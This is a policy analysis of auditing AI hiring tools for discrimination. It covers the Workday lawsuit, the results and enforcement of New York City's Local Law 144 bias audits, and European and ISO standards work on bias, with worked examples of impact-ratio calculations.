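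In the same ruling, the magistrate judge refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to demand them from the customers. Some customers had told the applicants' lawyers to ask Workday for the records. The judge did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. An auditor hired by a software provider would likewise need the employers' cooperation to get their applicant records.

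The age claims show why an audit report has to name the law it applies. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have read it the same way. Judge Lin let the claims proceed, and in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to allow an immediate appeal. For now, an auditor might have to apply one rule to applicants in Chicago and another to applicants in San Francisco.

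In September the applicants asked the court to certify the case as a class action, which would let them sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Workday argues that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

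If Judge Lin accepts that argument, an audit of Workday's software as a whole would provide little information about any one applicant. A useful report would have to name the feature, the version, the employer and the settings. If she certifies nationwide classes, figures for the whole product will matter much more.

Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence, because most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing even if the feature had a large effect on their chances. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), citing the plaintiffs, reports more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Determining the feature's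 effect would require comparing groups' selection rates with it on and off, which is the kind of evidence an audit could supply.

The applicants lack some of this evidence too. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

### The case for auditing now

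Some practitioners think the profession is too cautious. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, which uses an audit approach from KPMG, argues that auditors can do useful work before anyone settles the standards. Its example is SmartLoan-App, a fictional system that decides who gets a loan. To examine fairness, the auditor would check whether the company has policies on training data and bias, then compare approval rates by sex or age in a sample. To examine reliability, the auditor would rerun old applications and see whether the decisions came out the same.

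Compact also sensibly recommends that the report state the scope, criteria and period, disclose limits on the auditor's access, and avoid implying certainty about future performance.

The argument is convincing as far as the testing goes. An auditor can find that a tool selects 40% of one group and 25% of another without an international standard, and an employer is better off knowing. Compact's view that criteria should be "dynamic and adaptable" is less convincing. To keep audits consistent, Compact recommends using recognised frameworks and being open about the choice. But two auditors could follow that advice and still set different limits for the gap in approval rates, and the SmartLoan-App example doesn't set a limit.

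Compact also links substantive testing with reasonable assurance, and reviews of controls or documents with limited assurance. But auditors test controls for reasonable assurance too, and they should not give that level of assurance merely because they ran a statistical test.

Auditors can therefore do useful audits now if they give an opinion on a stated fairness measure or on controls, and resist pressure to present that opinion as a verdict on whether the system discriminates.

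### A model conclusion for the hiring tool

Suppose all 1,400 applicants applied to one British employer, and that groups A and B are ethnic groups. Another 40 people applied without stating their ethnic group, and the tool selected 10 of them. An auditor could write:

> We tested whether version 4.1 of the hiring tool met a limit that the provider and Employer X set in December 2024, before the first application: an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for ethnic groups A and B. This limit does not come from British law. We examined every application to Employer X in Great Britain from 1 January to 31 December 2025. The employer used a cut-off score of 60 throughout. The tool selected 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A (40%) and 100 of 400 from group B (25%). In our opinion, the tool did not meet the limit, because the impact ratio was 0.625. A further 40 applicants did not state their ethnic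 group. Whichever groups they belong to, the ratio lies between 0.57 and 0.69. This is a reasonable assurance conclusion under ISAE 3000 (Revised). It does not cover sex, disability or any other characteristic, other employers, versions or cut-offs, future applicants, or recruiters' decisions after the tool's selection. We did not have access to the outside language model that the tool uses. The result may indicate indirect discrimination under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, as in force on 2 March 2026. We give no opinion on whether the employer can justify it, which is a question for a tribunal or court. We prepared this report for the provider and Employer X.

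The range in the third paragraph comes from the two extreme ways of dividing the 40 applicants between the groups, which give (100 ÷ 430) ÷ (410 ÷ 1,010), or 0.57, and (110 ÷ 410) ÷ (400 ÷ 1,030), or 0.69. Both are below 0.8, so the missing answers cannot change the conclusion and the auditor does not need to disclaim. If the ratio had been 0.9 and the whole range above 0.8, the auditor would write that the tool met the limit and keep all the exclusions.

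The provider might prefer something like this:

> An independent audit to international standards has confirmed that our hiring tool is free from bias. The tool does not use applicants' ethnic origin, and the candidates it selects are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from.

The second sentence could be true, since the tool may receive no data on ethnic origin and does satisfy predictive parity. But neither fact supports the first sentence, and the statement doesn't give the impact ratio. It also leaves out the country, employer, version and period, so nobody could check it. "International standards" refers to how the auditor worked, but readers will probably think it describes how the tool performed.

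A provider could produce a statement like this from the model conclusion by quoting only the words "reasonable assurance" and the name of the standard. The auditor's contract should therefore require the provider to publish the conclusion in full or not at all, and to get the auditor's consent before summarising it in advertising.

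## What happened when New York City required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, the first law of its kind, prescribes the fairness measure rather than leaving the choice to companies and their auditors. Since 5 July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly *bias audit* and publish the impact ratios. A provider whose tool does badly on impact ratios cannot report predictive parity instead. The law's results are the best evidence so far on whether prescribing a measure is enough to make such audits informative.

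### What Local Law 144 requires

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left detailed rules and enforcement to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The law covers hiring and promotion for jobs in New York City. It places duties on employers and employment agencies but not on the companies that build the tools, mainly because few of those companies are within the city's jurisdiction.

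A tool comes under the law if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the department's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool as well as on the software. If one employer ranks applicants mainly by a hiring tool's score, and another treats the same score as one of several equal factors, only the first needs an audit.

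The auditor must have no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but the law sets few other requirements for who may do the work. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate the impact ratios.

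These two calculations can give very different results for the same tool. Suppose 525 of group A's 1,000 applicants and 175 of group B's 400 score above the hiring tool's median:

| Calculation | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate at a cut-off of 60 | 40% | 25% | 0.625 |
| Scoring rate | 52.5% | 43.75% | 0.83 |

A provider that supplies only scores and lets each employer set its own cut-off would report the second row. An applicant who read that row would not learn that the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off was 0.625.

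The employer has to post a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it began using the tool and the number of people left out because their sex or ethnic group was unknown. It must also notify candidates that it uses the tool. Employers have to offer an alternative process only where another law requires one, such as for a disabled applicant, although DLA Piper describes a right to opt out.

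The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.625 has complied and may keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply to the employer, but a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's discrimination laws.

### What 116 audits reported

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the results. Two of its authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. The department did not keep a public collection of audits, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers erased old results by posting each new audit at the same web address, so the team began saving permanent copies.

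By early November 2024, researchers had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of them used applicant-tracking software. That software often includes AI, but not always of a kind the law covers.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's. The remaining sets showed no clear pattern.

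An audit counts toward the 53% if even one of its ratios is below 0.8. An audit covering two sexes, seven ethnic categories and their 14 combinations reports up to 23 ratios, and some of the groups are so small that their ratios can fall below 0.8 by chance. The 53% figure therefore does not show that half the tools discriminate. When Gerchick and colleagues counted each comparison by sex, by race or by both as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8.

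Auditors did not all apply the formula the same way. Dividing by the highest rate can never give more than 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. Suppose a third group, C, had 20 applicants and the hiring tool selected 12 of them, or 60%. Group B's ratio is 0.42 if group C is the benchmark, but 0.625 if the auditor considers group C too small and uses group A instead. Group C's own ratio is then 1.5. The law lets auditors omit the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, as group C does here, so the published audit might not include group C's ratio.

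### Weak evidence that the rules allow

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rules require the employer to state how many applicants have missing data, but not to work out how much they could change the results.

Gerchick and colleagues did this themselves, using the bounding method described earlier. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that these people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as applicants whose data was known.

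The two assumptions can lower a good published ratio by different amounts. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 people from group A and 144 of 400 from group B, a ratio of 0.9, and another 200 people have not stated their group. If all 200 belong to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's rate is 144 ÷ 600, or 24%, and the ratio is 0.6. If only 57 belong to group B, its proportionate share, and the tool rejected those 57, the ratio is 0.79.

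Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is unlikely to hold. The 70% therefore measures how little the published figures rule out and is not an estimate of how many tools miss the threshold. Employers could have narrowed the range by publishing the selection rate for people whose group was unknown, but the law does not require this.

The rules also allow an auditor to pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analyses. Pooling may explain this, and would make it lawful, but an applicant could not learn from such a report how the company's own use of the tool had affected people like her.

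Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, show that pooling results across positions can hide adverse impact in individual ones. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that the provider pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, using scores from online games. Across all the applications, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Every other group's ratio was also above 0.8. But when they tested each position separately and corrected for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them.

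In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explains that a model might select too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced. Local Law 144 lets an auditor average results in the same way, although these audits were not conducted under it. The applications predate the law's enforcement and come from several countries, and only 40% of applicants had stated their race.

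### Errors and claims of passing

Auditors were responsible for other faults. If an employer has too little data of its own, the rules let the auditor use *test data*, meaning any data that do not come from real use of the tool. Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data, and another 9% did not make clear what kind of data they used. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. About half of each invented group will score above the median in such a test, so a ratio near 1 is almost guaranteed, however the real tool treats people. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

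Required information was often missing as well. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits. In 62% they could not identify the job, which the law does not require employers to name. Some reports gave selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. Only 13 of the 25 reports they had found for 2023 had a counterpart for 2024, although an employer must get a new audit every year to keep using a tool.

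*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners, who described further problems. According to the preprint, which covers 16 of the interviews, auditors still inferred race and sex from names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Some employers had asked another department of their own organisation to do the audit, and argued that this made it independent. An auditor pointed out that the city's guidance barely covered sampling, so a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

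Companies nevertheless advertised these audits confidently. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that marked every result green, meaning "clear", based on test data alone. One provider wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, even in audits where the demographic group of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor said a tool had failed in any respect.

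The law sets no pass mark, so a tool can only pass a standard that somebody else has chosen. But when enforcement began, journalists reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. This is the expectation gap that the Tokyo study group described, in a city where the audits are compulsory and the results are public.

### Why so few employers published anything

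An employer that publishes no audit may be breaking the law, or the law may not apply to it. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how common each case was. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

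The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool did not "substantially assist" decisions, or might be keeping its audit private. They called this *null compliance*, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that do not. Of the 26 firms that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

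This fault lies in the text of the law and the rules. The preprint of *Auditing Work* also examined 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the department kept them.

Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues estimated that an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, for ignoring the law, although it is unclear whether the fine applies to each tool, job or applicant. A published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination claim that would cost the employer much more. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the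 students began their search.

In the reports the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Some auditors said that, in their experience, many or even most tools on the market would miss that threshold. If they are right, the published audits overrepresent tools that meet it. But their evidence is anecdotal, and their clients may not be typical. The later figure of 53% is consistent with the students' result because it is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, and an audit usually contains many ratios.

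### The Comptroller's audit of the city

Enforcement could have reduced some of these problems, since a regulator can ask an employer questions that a student cannot. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025, "ineffective".

The department mostly waited for complaints. To test this approach, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to send the complaint to the employer it was about.

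The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers posted the results. In its review, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

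Nobody has ruled on the 17 possible violations, and some companies may account for several of them. The comparison may also make compliance look better than it was, because the department took the 32 companies from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore could not identify employers that should have published an audit but had not.

The department's head at the time had already told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that the city had given it no new resources for the task, and that it had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The first two points are fair criticisms of the council and mayor who gave it the job. The third is weak, because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, and most of those who phoned to complain would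 probably not have got through.

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

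Those refusals matter more than the promises because they left the department dependent on complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and the department itself cited a lack of resources. Timko and Schmidt expect firmer enforcement, but they work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in the Gerchick study and would gain business if enforcement became firmer.

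### What the city changed in 2026

The department has since acquired some of the resources it lacked. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, had a reputation for aggressive enforcement when he ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, and in November it advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

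It is not yet clear how much of this capacity will go to Local Law 144. Levine's other priorities include pricing and subscription cancellation, and the rules the department had proposed by November concerned hidden fees and AI chatbots. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025, and there is no clear sign that the department has imposed a penalty since. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, but a study does not close the gaps in the definition or the rules on data.

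### How employers and auditors defend themselves

Employers can say that they followed the definition the city gave them. An employer that weighs a tool's score equally with other factors is outside the law, and is not evading it by saying so. Employers that published low ratios took a legal risk that competitors avoided by publishing nothing, and they gained no protection from discrimination claims. This is a good defence for an individual employer but a weaker one for employers as a group, because people who knew how the rules were made told Groves and colleagues that large employers and providers had lobbied to narrow the definition.

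Auditors mostly blame the rules and the providers. One called the provider the only adversary in the process, and others said that non-disclosure agreements had kept them from the data they needed. The employer has the legal duty to have the tool audited, but the provider often holds the records, and the law gives the auditor no right to see them. This explains why data are incomplete, but it does not excuse random scores or a claim that a tool has passed when almost nobody's demographic group is known.

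Some auditors also think the law had benefits that the published ratios do not show. Clients who had insisted that they could not be biased, because they collected no data on ethnicity, had to look at their results. One auditor said the work gave companies a document describing their AI system that staff outside the technical team could discuss. Another thought the law was flawed but would make later ones better. Auditors have a motive to see benefits because they sell these services. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company Eticas sells software for complying with the law, nevertheless list the law's data requirements, choice of groups and metrics among the matters that need attention in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

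Adding a pass mark alone, such as a minimum ratio of 0.8, would probably make the published audits less informative. An employer with a ratio of 0.625 would have a stronger reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool, to pool its data with employers that had better results, or to report scoring rates instead of selection rates. Lawmakers would first have to settle which tools are covered, whose data count and how to treat people whose group is unknown, and then give someone the power and staff to check.

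## Building standards for assurance about discrimination

New York's lawmakers prescribed a formula but left auditors to decide for themselves how to handle missing answers, pooled records and many other matters. A technical standard could settle most of these. It is less clear that a standard could, or should, set the largest acceptable gap between groups.

### Four things a standard can fix

A standard can specify the vocabulary and methods of measurement, how a company manages its AI systems, the limits that results must meet, or the competence auditors need. The main international documents come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and none of them sets limits for results.

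| Document | What it fixes | What it lets someone certify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) | Vocabulary and methods of measurement | Nothing, because it contains no requirements | Which measure suits the case |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) | Methods for treating bias | At most, that a provider followed the steps | Whether the remaining gap is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | The company's management process | That the company runs a management system for AI | How any tool treats any group |
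| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Competence of auditors | That a certification firm is fit to audit against 42001 | Whether the firm can test a tool for discrimination |
| None | Limits on results | Nothing | How large a gap is too large |

TR 24027 defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others. By that definition, a rule that nurses must hold a licence is a bias. Its definition of a fair result excludes "unjust discrimination", which doesn't help an auditor whose client wants to know whether a tool discriminates.

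*How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide commissioned by Equinet, the network of Europe's national equality bodies, explains that a technical report (TR) only describes the state of the art. A technical specification (TS) is more prescriptive, but standards bodies use it where experts have not yet reached consensus. TS 12791 also covers only classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers), so it may fit poorly if the hiring tool uses a chatbot-style model that writes an assessment of each applicant.

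A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would show a buyer that the provider has assigned responsibility for AI risks, sets objectives and reviews its progress. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for firms that certify management systems, so that these firms can be checked too.

### How a European standard gains legal force

Companies follow ISO documents voluntarily, and doing so has no automatic legal effect. The EU can attach such an effect to a *harmonised standard*, in five steps:

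1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards. For the AI Act it did so in 2023 and revised the request in 2025, covering ten areas from risk management to data quality.
2. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the result against the AI Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
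5. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

The European Commission says this presumption puts the burden on public authorities to disprove compliance. A provider may comply in some other way, but must then show that it has done so. The Commission also says it chose not to simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting 42001 as a European standard anyway, but without the legal presumption.

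The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so if a rejected applicant from group B sues for indirect discrimination, the employer still has to justify the disadvantage, whatever standard the provider followed. A record of careful testing may help the employer's case, but a court can find it insufficient.

### Who assesses whom

The Act treats two kinds of AI system as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need safety approval from an outside assessor, such as many medical devices. According to slides from the certification company BSI (2026), the assessor examines the provider's quality management system, reviews the technical documentation, and verifies models and datasets.

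The second kind covers a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. For biometric systems such as face recognition, the provider needs an outside assessor (a *notified body*) unless it has fully applied harmonised standards. For the other listed uses, the provider assesses itself. The hiring tool's provider would check its own quality management system, documentation and development process, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and enter the tool in an EU database.

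Mittelstadt considers self-assessment a weaker form of oversight than third-party assessment. Self-assessment can also create a new expectation gap, because an employer who sees the CE mark on a hiring tool may assume that an independent expert has tested it, when perhaps nobody outside the provider has examined it. Providers can still choose to hire an auditor.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in regulated products from August 2028. The lawmakers' agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, mentions the delayed preparation of standards. Without the postponement, providers would have had to comply before the standards existed.

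### EN 18286 and the wait for a bias standard

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the European route. The public enquiry on the draft closed in January 2026, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft missed both approval thresholds, one based on the number of countries in favour and the other on their populations. The drafters received 1,288 comments. A revised text passed, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

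EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and monitoring after release. An auditor could use the standard today to give an opinion on a provider's controls. The standard doesn't give the provider a presumption of compliance with Article 10, which contains the duty to examine data for bias. The draft that went to enquiry, published in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), put its procedures for consulting people about their fundamental rights in an "informative" annex, which means they were guidance. If the final version kept that arrangement, a provider can follow the standard without using those procedures.

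The standard for bias is prEN 18283, where "pr" marks a draft. Work on it began in November 2024. Experts reviewed it at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and planned to send it to the Commission by mid-June. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's national standards body, lists a draft dated November 2026.

EN 18286 took about a year to get from its enquiry draft to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the bias standard would arrive around November 2027, a few weeks before providers of hiring tools need it. It could arrive sooner under an exceptional measure from October 2025, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, which allows AI standards to skip the second vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the standard's next version, so the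 bias standard could acquire legal force before experts' objections are answered.

### Bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer"

The scope of prEN 18283, published by DIN, includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by how they have specified the system. The standard's effect will depend heavily on how auditors interpret that phrase.

Suppose the hiring tool selects fewer women mainly because it marks down career gaps. If it learned this pattern from old data without anyone intending it, the bias is plainly unwanted. Mittelstadt gives a similar example of a CV-screening system that learns to associate career breaks with poor performance and so disadvantages people who took parental leave. But if the provider's specification asks for continuous employment, the provider wanted the tool to penalise gaps, and on a literal reading of the phrase, the same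 ratio of 0.625 is no longer unwanted bias.

The word "and" in the scope also leaves it unclear whether one party's objection is enough. A provider may accept a gap because closing it would reduce accuracy, while an employer who buys the tool finds the gap unacceptable.

The scope can be read more generously. It states that bias "includes" the unwanted kind, so other kinds may count as well. It also refers to the AI Act, which requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, whether or not the provider wants them. This reading is better because a company cannot narrow a statutory duty by writing a specification. But the auditor still has no test to apply, because courts decide what is justified.

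Mittelstadt argues that a general standard cannot define unwanted bias, because what counts as unwanted depends on the particular system. He expects this to be decided through providers' risk management and through *fundamental rights impact assessments*, in which the organisation using a system considers whom the system might harm. The hiring tool will often lack such an assessment, because the Act does not require one from ordinary private employers. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers.

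That leaves the provider's risk management, which is the subject of the draft standard prEN 18228. The draft contains methods for judging whether a provider's measures reduce risks to an acceptable level. Someone still has to decide what level is acceptable, and in practice the provider will usually decide first.

Outsiders can challenge the decision later. The Act gives designated equality bodies a right to see a system's documentation, and if that isn't enough, they can ask market surveillance authorities to have the system tested. Mittelstadt urges them to look closely at how providers decide which biases are unwanted. For the hiring tool, an equality body could check when the provider added the requirement of continuous employment to the specification. If the provider did so after seeing the ratio of 0.625, its explanation deserves little trust.

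### The dispute over who may set a limit

The standard could set a limit rather than leave the decision to providers. Critics object that standards bodies have no authority to define a fundamental right. Mittelstadt points out that manufacturers play the central role in these bodies, while civil society groups often lack the money and staff to take part. He therefore expects the drafters to avoid the question. The drafters of ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, did something similar when they followed existing norms in international law.

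Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, describe a dilemma that other commentators have also raised. Standards bodies can answer such questions on their own, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek agreement among groups with conflicting interests, which may be impossible. Davis and Schmidt also see a practical risk that a standard will be too vague to guide anyone, or too prescriptive for the range of systems and values it has to cover.

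In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the standards. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Its officials attend the meetings and advise on the law but do not draft the standards. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

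The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2025). Two days later, she announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC say this committee has drawn the widest participation of any European work on AI standards, and Equinet takes part. But without the list of experts and the minutes, outsiders cannot check how much influence each group has.

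Others need something to measure against. The American and Canadian accountancy institutes have named the lack of suitable criteria as an obstacle to AI assurance, and companies in the InfoJobs project wanted recommended thresholds. Their strongest argument is that nothing can be assured without thresholds. If a standard requires a provider to measure and manage bias but sets no limit, an auditor can confirm only that the provider measured a gap and recorded its response.

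That version is too strong, because an auditor can give assurance that the ratio was 0.625 without anyone having set a limit. The auditor does need a limit to conclude that the ratio was acceptable, but it can come from outside the standard. A legislature or regulator could set one, or the parties could declare one in advance.

The critics have the better case on who should choose, and the legal presumption strengthens it by in effect letting private bodies decide which gaps public authorities examine first. Suppose a harmonised standard set the minimum ratio at 0.8 and a tool scored 0.81. Authorities would have to presume that the tool complied with the relevant part of the AI Act. Yet in *Seymour-Smith* the British courts ended up treating a ratio of about 0.89 as a disadvantage that needed justifying.

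### Three designs applied to the hiring tool

A future standard could handle limits in three ways. Applied to the same 1,400 applicants, they produce these results:

| Design | Invented rule | Result for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| One numerical limit everywhere | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 among all applicants | Fails in every country at 0.625 |
| Limits set by each country or sector | Country X: at least 0.8 among all applicants. Country Y: at least 0.8 among qualified applicants | Fails in X at 0.625 and passes in Y at 0.96 |
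| One procedure, with values declared locally | Employer 1 declares a limit of 0.8. Employer 2 declares 0.6 | Fails for employer 1 and passes for employer 2. Both reports show 0.625 |

A single limit is easy to understand and lets buyers compare products, but it would also push providers towards odd corrections. To reach 0.8 without changing group A's results, the tool would have to select 128 people from group B. Only 120 applicants in that group are qualified, so at least eight of those selected would be unqualified. The provider could instead reject another 88 people from group A, which would raise the ratio to just over 0.8 without helping anyone in group B.

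The single limit would also pass some unlawful results and fail some lawful ones. A ratio of 0.85 can be unlawful in both Britain and South Africa, while a ratio of 0.625 can be lawful in Britain if the employer justifies it, and in South Africa if it results from a proper employment equity plan.

Limits set by country would have a better democratic basis, because a parliament could debate them. The hiring tool passes in country Y because the test there compares only qualified applicants, of whom the tool selects 64% in group A and 66.7% in group B. A legislature could reasonably prefer that comparison, although somebody would have to establish who is qualified. But with 27 EU countries and six protected characteristics, hiring alone would need 162 limits. National limits would also fit better in each country's equality law than in a harmonised standard, whose purpose is to give providers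 one set of rules for the whole EU market.

Setting limits by sector has some appeal because people in a sector know which mistakes do the most harm. Healthcare is already moving in this direction, with a proposed ISO/IEC document on identifying and treating bias in AI used by health organisations. But a sector's own habits can be the problem. If an industry has always marked people down for career gaps, its experts may regard the resulting difference between men and women as normal. A limit can also fail to transfer between places within one country, as Jafta and colleagues showed using simulated cities.

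The third design fixes the procedure but leaves value judgments to employers. The standard would define selection and the applicant pool, prescribe how to calculate uncertainty and the effect of missing answers, and require employers to set a limit in writing before anyone sees the results. Two auditors would then produce the same figures from the same records. If their verdicts differed, as in the table, a reader could see that the employers had chosen different limits.

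The obvious weakness is employer 2, which can choose a lenient limit and advertise a pass. A standard could reduce this risk with a few rules:

- The provider and the auditor may not set the limit by themselves.
- Whoever sets it must give reasons and consult people the tool affects, for instance through an equality body or a works council.
- Where the law or a regulator has set a stricter limit, that one applies.
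- The conclusion must state the measured ratio next to the limit and name whoever chose the limit.

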